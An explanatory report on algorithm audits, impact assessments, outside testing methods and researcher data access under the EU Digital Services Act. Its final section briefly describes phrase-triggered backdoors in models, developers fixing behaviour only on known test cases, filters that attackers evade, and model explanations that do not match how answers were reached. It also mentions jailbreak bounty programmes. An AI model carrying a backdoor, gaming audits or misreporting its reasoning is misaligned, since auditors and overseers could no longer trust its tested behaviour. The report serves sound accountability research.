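# Audits, impact assessments and other outside scrutiny of deployed algorithms: what companies and engineers must do

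## What audits and impact assessments are, and why outsiders need the company's help

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an automated system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. An impact assessment is a structured account of who a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation usually writes it before putting the system into use. Both practices developed around software that ranks job applicants, sets prices, scores borrowers and chooses what people see online. People use both terms loosely and often confuse them with evaluation, verification and certification.

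Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores résumés and passes the top scorers to a recruiter. An engineer at the vendor runs 10,000 old applications through it and finds that it passes 30% of the men and 21% of the women. This is an evaluation, and its result so far is just those two pass rates. Before switching the tool on, the employer's personnel department writes an impact assessment, noting that applicants with career breaks may score low, that many of them will be women, and that a recruiter will reread a sample of the rejected résumés every month.

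An audit starts from a requirement, such as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. The auditor checks where the 10,000 applications came from, recomputes the ratio of selection rates (21 divided by 30, or 0.70) and reports that the tool falls short. A certificate is an independent body's written statement that something meets a named standard. If that standard covers only how the vendor manages its AI projects, the vendor can hold a valid certificate and still sell a tool with a ratio of 0.70.

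### The terms, more exactly

An evaluation is any measurement of how a model or system behaves, whether or not anyone compares the result with a standard. Audits usually contain evaluations. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting test results, treats the evaluation as the assessment that auditors run on a model during an audit. Verification is narrower, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confirming whether one specific claim or property is true. If the résumé vendor states that its model never receives applicants' names, verifying the claim means checking the model's inputs.

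The standard definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard, a contract or the organisation's own policies, but they must exist beforehand. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO publishes with its sister body for electrical standards, explains that the auditor otherwise does not know what information to collect. Four British regulators went further in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), writing that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Assurance here means how confident the auditor's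 conclusion entitles a reader to be.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes external audits from impact assessments by their output. An external audit has to determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, while an impact assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks. The paper's six authors are all affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that performs audits, so they have some interest in a sharp distinction, but it is still useful. Timing separates the two less clearly. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) recommends assessments throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release, with updates as needed.

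In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is a third party's statement that something fulfils specified requirements. When a company makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone.

| | Who does the work | Against what criteria | Before or after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone who can run the test | None needed | Either |
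| Verification | Anyone who can see the evidence | One specific claim | Either, once there is a claim to check |
| Impact assessment | Usually the developer or deployer | A set of questions, with no pass mark | Usually before, with later updates |
| Audit | The organisation, a customer or partner, or an independent outsider | Requirements fixed in advance | Either |
| Certification | An independent body | A named standard | Either, once the evidence is in |

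### Two origins

The word "audit", as applied to algorithms, came from two sources. One was the social-science audit study. To detect housing discrimination, researchers and civil-rights groups sent pairs of testers, alike in income and manner but of different race, to ask the same landlord about the same flat. Others tested employers with matched applicants or invented résumés. One pair proves little, since the landlord may have let the flat between the two visits, but a consistent gap over hundreds of pairs is strong evidence, and researchers can collect it without the landlord's permission. In 2014 *Auditing Algorithms*, a paper by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, argued for testing internet platforms in a similar way. Journalists and academics took up the method. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a score that US courts used to predict reoffending, and found that it falsely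 flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, and do not claim to have found them all.

The other source was the inspection of accounts, aircraft and medical devices, where the organisation being inspected gives the auditor access. By 2022, according to the field survey *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google all had internal teams auditing their own algorithms. New York City passed a law in 2021, in effect from 2023, that requires independent bias audits of hiring tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms to undergo a yearly external audit. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom carry out audits itself or commission a report from a "skilled person". *Law and the Emerging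 Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) traces the beginnings of an auditing industry to these European and British provisions.

The two traditions never merged, and definitions of "audit" still differ. For Birhane and colleagues, an audit is any independent assessment of a named target that measures it against articulated expectations and aims at accountability. A journalist with no access to the company can meet that test. Lam and colleagues hold that outside scrutiny without adequate access is not conventionally an audit. The British regulators use "audit" as an umbrella term that includes impact assessments. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and still found ambiguous terminology in the 58 they kept. From here on, "audit" excludes impact assessments but includes ProPublica's work, because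 that work was systematic, had a criterion and ended in a published finding.

### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee, the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation, typically as its customer. For example, the employer might check the résumé vendor before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certification firm or a government agency, audits the organisation.

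Scholars of algorithms use the same three labels differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) define a second-party auditor as a contractor hired by the developer, including a big consultancy, and a third party as someone with no contract at all. An accounting firm that a social media platform pays for its yearly European audit is therefore a second party under the scholars' scheme, but a third party under ISO's if it is independent. Birhane and colleagues, who sort by contract alone, call it an "internal" auditor. The standards do not fully agree with each other either. ISO's auditing guidelines place regulators among third parties, while the ISO/IEC vocabulary lists some of them as second parties, on the ground that they represent users.

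This report uses "third party" as ISO's auditing guidelines do, so the term covers regulators and also paid audit firms if they are independent. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still a first party. Readers can't tell from the term "third-party" who paid for an audit. For example, the job-screening company pymetrics hired two academics, Wilson and Mislove, who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results in full. Many of their peers objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", because the company had funded it and several pymetrics employees were co-authors. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for presenting a weak or narrow audit as if it were a proper check.

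Auditors with more access to a system tend to publish less about it. Internal teams can see everything but seldom publish. When Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, the story made headlines in 2018 partly because such findings rarely become public. Costanza-Chock, one of the researchers behind the field survey, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders with no contract do publish, but they have the least access to the system.

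### Model, system and organisation

An auditor also has to decide what to examine. In the résumé tool, the model turns text into a score. The system includes the model, the software that extracts text from a PDF, the cut-off score and the screen on which the recruiter sees the results. If the extraction software garbles résumés laid out in two columns, the model can do well on every clean test file while the system turns away good applicants. An auditor who examines the whole organisation also looks at who may change the cut-off, whether anyone retests after an update and where complaints go.

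Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. They draw a comparison with aviation, where two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators pointed to control software that went into service without adequate review and to pilots who hadn't been trained to counter its errors. Testing one part on its own can easily miss such failures in how parts of a system work together.

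Brundage and colleagues extend the argument to the whole organisation. They write about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model can also do harm inside the company that built it without being released, and an audit of released products would miss that harm. Auditing the whole organisation is less precise, however, because the soundness of a company's decision-making, unlike a selection rate, is a matter of judgement, and two competent auditors may judge it differently.

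### Why a deployed system is hard to check from outside

A rejected applicant knows only her own résumé and result. She would need the results of many other applicants to learn whether the tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women. The employer sees all of its own applicants but may know little about how the tool works, while the vendor knows the most. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum describes this as a chain of information gaps from developer to deployer to the public, in which the regulator also lacks information.

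Even pooling cases is difficult for outsiders when a service is personalised, because no two users get the same output. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal had to create 100 automated accounts and have them watch videos to find out what TikTok's recommendation algorithm would learn about viewers. Some models now retrain on the user's own device, so each device has a different version.

Companies may also retrain a model weekly or even daily, and the regulators point out that earlier performance figures may no longer hold after retraining. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. An outsider may not notice the change. If a tester collects half of her data before an update and half after it, her combined results may not accurately describe either version.

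Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Outsiders who cannot get access to a product sometimes test a stand-in. Researchers studying Proctorio, a commercial product, ran their tests on OpenCV, the open-source software it is built on. This can work, but the findings apply to the product only as far as the stand-in resembles it. Companies have some good reasons to withhold information, such as protecting users' privacy and keeping useful details from attackers. They are also simply reluctant to share it, as auditors told the British regulators. Researchers who use automated tools to collect data from websites run a legal risk.

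Legal powers help regulators find out why an algorithm behaves as it does. Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Someone comparing prices from outside could have noticed that the cheapest room was not at the top. Testing inputs and outputs can show that a problem exists, but generally not its cause or remedy.

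*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent assessment, and distinguishes it from transparency (how much information is available) and explainability (whether a person can follow the decision). A model may be too complex for anyone to explain and still be auditable, if its makers have kept documentation, traceable data and logs. To check one rejection from last spring, an auditor would need the version of the model that ran that day, the résumé text as the model received it, the score and the cut-off. Outsiders can't reconstruct these afterwards, and neither can the companies that built and ran the tool unless an engineer arranged to store them.

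## Testing a system from the outside, and the permission and data this takes

An outsider without those records can still send a system inputs, or watch what it shows people, and look for patterns. Testers mostly do this in four ways: they submit paired inputs, run sock-puppet accounts, collect pages or outputs automatically, or use data that real users donate. All four work with black-box access, which lets the tester see only the system's inputs and outputs. White-box access would also let the tester see the model's internals.

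### Paired inputs

As in the old housing test of landlords, the tester writes two inputs that differ in one trait, submits both and compares the results. For the résumé tool, she would take a real résumé, make one copy with a man's name and one with a woman's, record both scores, and repeat this with several hundred résumés. The copies are otherwise identical, so a consistent gap in scores must come from the name.

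An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, used a randomised version of the method on five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities and asked the models to score them. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower. The gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the cut-off. These figures may not hold for the newer models released since.

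A name that suggests ethnicity may also suggest age or social class, and the tester can't tell which of these affected the score. Language models can also score the same résumé differently on two tries, so the tester has to submit each copy several times. A finding of no difference is the easiest result to misread, because a paired test covers only the trait the tester chose to vary. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, and more of the women have taken them. Swapping the names doesn't change the scores, but the tool still passes 30% of the men and 21% of the women.

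### Sock-puppet accounts

A social media feed responds to a user's whole history, so testing it requires accounts with known histories. In a sock-puppet audit, the tester creates artificial accounts, gives them different histories and records what the platform shows each of them. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) uses a typical design to test whether browsing other websites affects YouTube's recommendations. Each sock puppet starts with a fresh browser profile. Four groups then visit 20 news articles each from one part of the political spectrum, a fifth group visits pages containing misinformation, and a control group visits nothing. The researchers then compare what YouTube recommends to each group.

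Artificial accounts often behave too simply for a platform to learn anything from them. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts posing as users aged 22 to 25. In a pilot, accounts passively watched many left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, and TikTok's recommendations hardly became more political. The researchers switched to a more active routine that included searching. Before measuring anything else, they checked whether about 60 recommended videos per account reflected its intended leaning. Without this check, they might have concluded that TikTok treats left and right alike, when it hadn't yet distinguished between the accounts.

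Personalisation noise is a separate problem. Two accounts with identical histories can see different things because they connect from different places or because the platform is running an experiment on one of them. Testers usually deal with this by running identical accounts side by side. If what two "left" accounts see differs as much as what a "left" and a "right" account see, the tester has no evidence that political leaning made the difference. Researchers also try to remove sources of noise. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, ran its browsers on machines inside the country and used each sock puppet only once, so that one run could not affect the next.

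Even a careful audit of this kind shows only what the platform would serve to someone who behaved like the script. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues warn in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) that small choices, such as session length, can change the conclusion. They still favour simulated users, partly because a platform's own account of itself can be wrong. They cite a test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

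### Automated collection

When the material is public, the tester may not need a persona. A script visits a list of pages or runs a list of searches on a schedule, and saves each result with the time. Researchers track prices, advertisements and search rankings this way. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) studied YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Scripts with no user history opened a random news video, let autoplay choose the next four, and recorded up to 20 recommendations for each video. The researchers then labelled the recommended videos by type of source and political orientation.

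As *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out, automated audits like these reveal an algorithm's baseline, before any user's activity has affected it. Few viewers see that baseline, because most have a history of activity. Similarly, a tester can send thousands of prompts to a language model through the developer's programming interface (API), but the consumer app may add its own instructions, filters and memory of past chats, and so answer differently.

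Scripts that collect posts late miss those that have already disappeared. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded the posts that TikTok recommended to a test account before the German election of February 2025, then checked whether they were still available. By 4 March, 23% were not. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the rest. A researcher who started collecting in March would have seen a noticeably tamer campaign.

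### Data donated by real users

Donated data show what actual people saw. Volunteers either install a browser extension that records their feed, or use their right under European law to request a copy of their personal data from the platform and pass it on. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation published *YouTube Regrets*, based on an extension that 37,380 volunteers installed to report videos they wished they hadn't watched. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the reported videos.

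The 71% figure measures neither the share of recommendations that are regrettable nor how often an ordinary viewer meets a bad one. The people who install such an extension are also probably more worried about YouTube than most.

Mozilla's follow-up, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), dealt with part of this problem by assigning volunteers to groups at random. The extension gave 22,722 people a button to reject a video, and the feedback the button sent to YouTube depended on the volunteer's group. "Dislike" prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 43% for "Don't recommend channel". Volunteers are still not typical users, but random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the comparison between buttons is sound.

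Other gaps are harder to close. Browser extensions can't record what happens inside a phone app, where many people do most of their scrolling. Bekavac and Mayer also note that posts may vanish before a donor hands over her history, leaving researchers with a list of posts they can no longer view.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tool selects 10% of one group and 8% of another. A tester with a small sample may miss this gap, or may see a gap in a tool that has none. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If the cases are independent, the number needed in each group is roughly

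n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the two conventions. For 10% and 8% this gives 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 cases per group. For 50% and 40% it gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. It is 0.80 in both examples, exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, but the more selective tool takes about eight times as many cases to test. Tools that pick a few people from a large pool are therefore the hardest to check from outside.

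Pairing reduces the number needed, because each résumé is compared with itself under a different name. If 4% of résumés pass only under the first name and 2% pass only under the second, about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect the same two-point gap. Sock-puppet audits need more observations, because videos shown to the same account resemble one another. A test with 25 accounts and 60 videos each yields 1,500 videos, but with a correlation of 0.1 within accounts, they carry about as much information as 217 independent ones (1,500 divided by 1 + 59 × 0.1). Adding accounts therefore helps much more than showing each account more videos.

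### Terms of service, bans and closed interfaces

Large platforms' terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which rules out two of the four methods unless the company makes an exception. In the United States, breaking such terms for research is probably not a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination, a federal judge held that violating a public website's terms does not by itself violate the main computer-crime statute. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers.

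When a company closes an interface, it stops many researchers at once. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* adds that YouTube's API no longer offers the functions that a series of audits relied on. Outside testing is easier when a company sells access to anyone. Gender Shades, a 2018 test of commercial face-analysis services, needed no special permission from the vendors.

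### Safe harbours and channels for reporting flaws

A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that good-faith testers will not face lawsuits or bans for their research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue such testers (a legal safe harbour) and to protect their accounts from suspension (a technical one). Testers need both because someone looking for harmful outputs sends the same prompts as someone who wants to use those outputs, and automated enforcement can't easily tell the two apart. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research.

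Testers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form for AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes, and a way to share reports with other developers, since an attack that works on one model often works on others. Security researchers have had similar arrangements for decades.

AI companies offer parts of this:

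- OpenAI has paid for reports of security bugs since 2023. In 2025 it opened a separate programme, by application and under a non-disclosure agreement, with $25,000 for a prompt that could get GPT-5 past its safeguards on ten questions about biology.
- Anthropic's disclosure policy protects good-faith security research, and in 2025 it offered invited testers up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics.
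- Google started a reward programme for AI products in October 2025, but told researchers to report jailbreaks and harmful content through the ordinary feedback button.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a model safe harbour for AI research that any of its clients can adopt. Protections like this one work fairly well for a researcher who finds a way to steal data, but they offer much less to one who wants to create 200 accounts to test whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women.

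### Access by law: Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act legally requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. The duty covers research on "systemic risks", which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises as including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or minors. Researchers have two routes to access, depending on whether the data are public.

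| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and their view counts | Posts that users reported, internal moderation guidelines |
| Who may apply | Researchers who meet the criteria, including those at non-profits | Researchers at a research organisation, after vetting |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator where the platform is established, usually Ireland's |
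| Obtained by September 2026 | Incomplete data from research interfaces | Nothing |

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for access to internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure, and show that the data and time frames they request are necessary and proportionate. Their research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU or measures against those risks, and they must publish the results free of charge. Applicants do not have to live in the EU.

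The procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator in her own country or directly to the regulator where the platform is established.
2. If she applies at home, that regulator gives a non-binding opinion. The regulator of the platform's country decides, within about 80 working days.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
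4. The platform may ask for amendments, and a dispute can go to mediation.
5. The two sides sign agreements and access begins. The law firm Matheson notes that the researcher can lose access at any time if she breaks its terms.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their failed application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of the seven criteria, including proof that they were researchers, although they worked full time at two universities. Their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They had written the application like a grant proposal, and now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers and data-protection officers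 from the start.

Such help costs money. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win funding and need funding to get through the application for data.

Regulators had received 49 applications for internal data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One of the earliest came from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which wants to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI-written summary. By mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened, regulators had approved none, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. The first applicants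 were partly testing an unfamiliar procedure, so later ones may do better.

### The decision against X

Enforcement has so far centred on public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists four of these failures: X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications poorly, restricted how much data researchers could get and for how long, and forbade them by contract to collect data independently. Platforms often cite confidentiality to justify limiting access. That argument is hard to take seriously in X's case, because X had been selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

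In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to put this right. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. It has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, particularly its audit measures. Bekavac and Palmieri also point out that removing the contractual ban does not give researchers a right to scrape, and X could still block scrapers by technical means. X is contesting the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the challenge.

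The Commission has also provisionally found that Meta and TikTok breached the same rule, and has accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. At the end of August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the services covered, because of its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the duties to apply from January 2027. Researchers could then request OpenAI's internal data, though it is unclear how far the designation extends beyond search to ordinary chat.

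### What the research interfaces deliver

Researchers who are granted access to a platform's data receive less than users see. Bekavac and Mayer ran one Instagram account for several months before the 2024 US election and one TikTok account around the German election, and recorded over 4,000 recommended posts. They could retrieve about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts through the two companies' research interfaces.

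These percentages come from only two accounts, which mostly followed politics. The Instagram loss reflects a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of posts in the same sample. The TikTok loss is close to the share of posts that had disappeared from TikTok itself by early March, so much of it may come from deletion rather than from the interface.

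The missing context is a more lasting problem. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 data fields to the user's browser but only 100 to researchers. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record whether Meta had attached a warning to the post or limited its distribution. Researchers can see that a post did badly but can't tell whether Meta limited its reach. Stories and live streams usually disappear before the interfaces capture them. Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available.

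### Independence by permission

Access that a company grants has a deeper weakness. The best-known example is one of the most ambitious studies of social media so far. In 2020 Meta let a team of outside academics study the effects of Facebook and Instagram on the US election. Meta's staff handled the raw data. The academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the papers' conclusions. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the experiments, which enrolled more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. For three months some users saw posts in chronological order, while a comparison group kept the usual algorithmic ranking. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes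 did not measurably change.

The project appointed Michael Wagner as its independent observer. His 2023 assessment, *Independence by Permission*, described the research as rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. The academics depended on Meta's employees to tell them what data existed, which made it hard to request data they didn't know about.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues gave this objection some support the following year in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They reported that Meta had introduced emergency changes to the Facebook feed around the election, while the experiment was running, and they estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24%. The comparison group therefore spent part of the study with a feed that contained less misinformation than usual. Guess and colleagues stood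 by their findings, and the experiment remains a valid comparison between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook used in those weeks. But it is weaker evidence about the ranking Facebook used the rest of the time, which is what most readers wanted to know about.

Without Meta's permission, though, nobody could have changed the feeds of so many people for three months. Outsiders can run smaller experiments without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder posts on X for 1,256 volunteers. Over ten days, showing people more or less hostile political content shifted their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The two experiments changed different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

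Article 40 removes part of the objection, since a regulator decides who gets access to internal data. Applicants still have to name the data they want, and Weller described the catalogues that platforms must publish for this purpose as superficial. Platforms have also largely decided which data counts as public. Bekavac and Palmieri conclude that researchers need to be able to scrape as well, because they can find what an official interface leaves out only by collecting data independently.

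### What engineers have to supply

Companies that want outsiders to be able to test their systems have to build a few things, starting with test accounts that are exempt from the fraud and spam filters. The ranking system should not be able to identify these accounts, or it may treat them differently from real users and make the results unreliable. Engineers can prevent this by storing the list of test accounts only in the enforcement software.

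A research interface should return what users received, including any warning labels and limits on distribution, and use the same identifiers as the public site. TikTok's interface uses the same identifiers, so Bekavac and Mayer could look up each video directly. Meta's uses different ones, so they had to match some posts by hand. When an item is missing, researchers could tell from a reason code whether the user deleted it, a moderator removed it or the interface never covered it.

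Every output should also carry a version label that stays the same until the model, the ranking rules or the surrounding filters change. Temporary measures and experiments on groups of users need labels as well. With a dated record of these labels, the academics working with Meta could have separated the weeks before the emergency changes from the weeks after. When outsiders test a model through an API, developers can keep an old version available long enough for them to finish.

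The query allowance has to be large enough for the test. Telling a 10% selection rate from an 8% rate takes about 6,400 cases in total. Meta's research library allows 1,000 queries a week. If a hiring tool had the same limit and each query tested one résumé, the test would take more than six weeks. A vendor that retrains weekly would have replaced the model six times before the test was finished.

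## How much access an auditor needs

Auditors who have a company's cooperation can see more than a system's inputs and outputs, but auditors and companies often disagree about how much more an audit requires. Experiments suggest that it depends on what the auditor wants to find out. An auditor checking whether a tool favours men gains more from extra queries than from access to the model's internals. If she suspects the company of falsifying the model's answers, she may learn nothing from queries alone.

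### From queries to staff interviews

Today's language models and many ranking tools are neural networks, which pass each input through a series of layers. The weights are numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer computes. The activations are a layer's outputs for one particular input. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score, or a probability for each possible next word. An auditor may see any of these, and may also see records and talk to people.

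| Kind of access | What the auditor of a résumé tool would see | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | The decision on each résumé she submits | Compare selection rates, run paired tests |
| Output probabilities (grey-box) | How confident the model was in each decision | Get precise estimates from fewer queries |
| Activations and weights (white-box) | Everything the model computes on the way to a decision | Search for inputs that make it fail, retrain it, check whether its layers encode gender |
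| Training data | The past hiring decisions the model learned from | Trace a bias to its source |
| Documents, code and logs | Design choices, internal test results, incident reports | Check whether the vendor knew of a problem and what it did |
| Staff interviews | What engineers remember but never wrote down | Fill gaps in the records |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to training data, documents and code "outside-the-box" access. Brundage and colleagues would add meeting notes and accounts of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed training run.

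Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that auditors with less than about three weeks usually have to rely on existing tests, because they can't design new ones or rerun those that fail. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators have sometimes had only one week. Auditors may also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a toxin doesn't show whether the model can do so.

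### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues begin by noting that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. She may miss a backdoor, for example, where someone has trained the model to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears, and no finite number of queries can rule one out.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for inputs that make it fail instead of guessing at them. Gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, let a program work towards such an input step by step. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether safety training only hid a harmful ability. Activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it processes an input, can offer some evidence that a fault is absent. If no classifier can tell from a chatbot's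 activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

A deployed chatbot often consists of a model with filters before and after it, and an auditor who can only send queries tests them all together. They can't tell whether a harmless answer came from a harmless model or from a filter that an attacker might get around.

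Query results can also mislead an auditor. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give often don't match how they reached the answer. Training data and design documents can help explain a fault, which queries seldom do.

Casper and colleagues conclude that audits which promise more scrutiny need more access, and that every audit report should state what access the auditor had. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, but the first rests mainly on a survey of techniques that need internal access, and those techniques may add little to a particular audit. Some of the paper's evidence can also be read for or against the first conclusion. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had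 developed them on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and then tried them on the closed ones. An auditor who can only query a closed model can do the same.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access shows how the actual system behaves, works on any kind of model and exposes fewer of the company's secrets than deeper access would. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more.

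### What companies want to protect

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) sets out companies' reasons for limiting auditors' access. The weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who steals a copy has the model. Competitors could use details of its architecture and training. Training data may include users' private posts, which data-protection law may forbid the company to share. Even output probabilities carry some risk, because researchers have used them to work out the size of a commercial model's internal layers.

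Companies can also have less respectable reasons for limiting auditors' access. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can shield a developer from copyright claims, and that vagueness about model versions would let a company show auditors one model and sell another. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI law, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

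One reply to the worry about leaks is that auditors can test a model without holding a copy of it, and that employees who move to a competitor may take more with them than auditors do. This seems right for model weights but less convincing for know-how, because an audit firm may work for several developers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that its staff could pass on ideas unintentionally.

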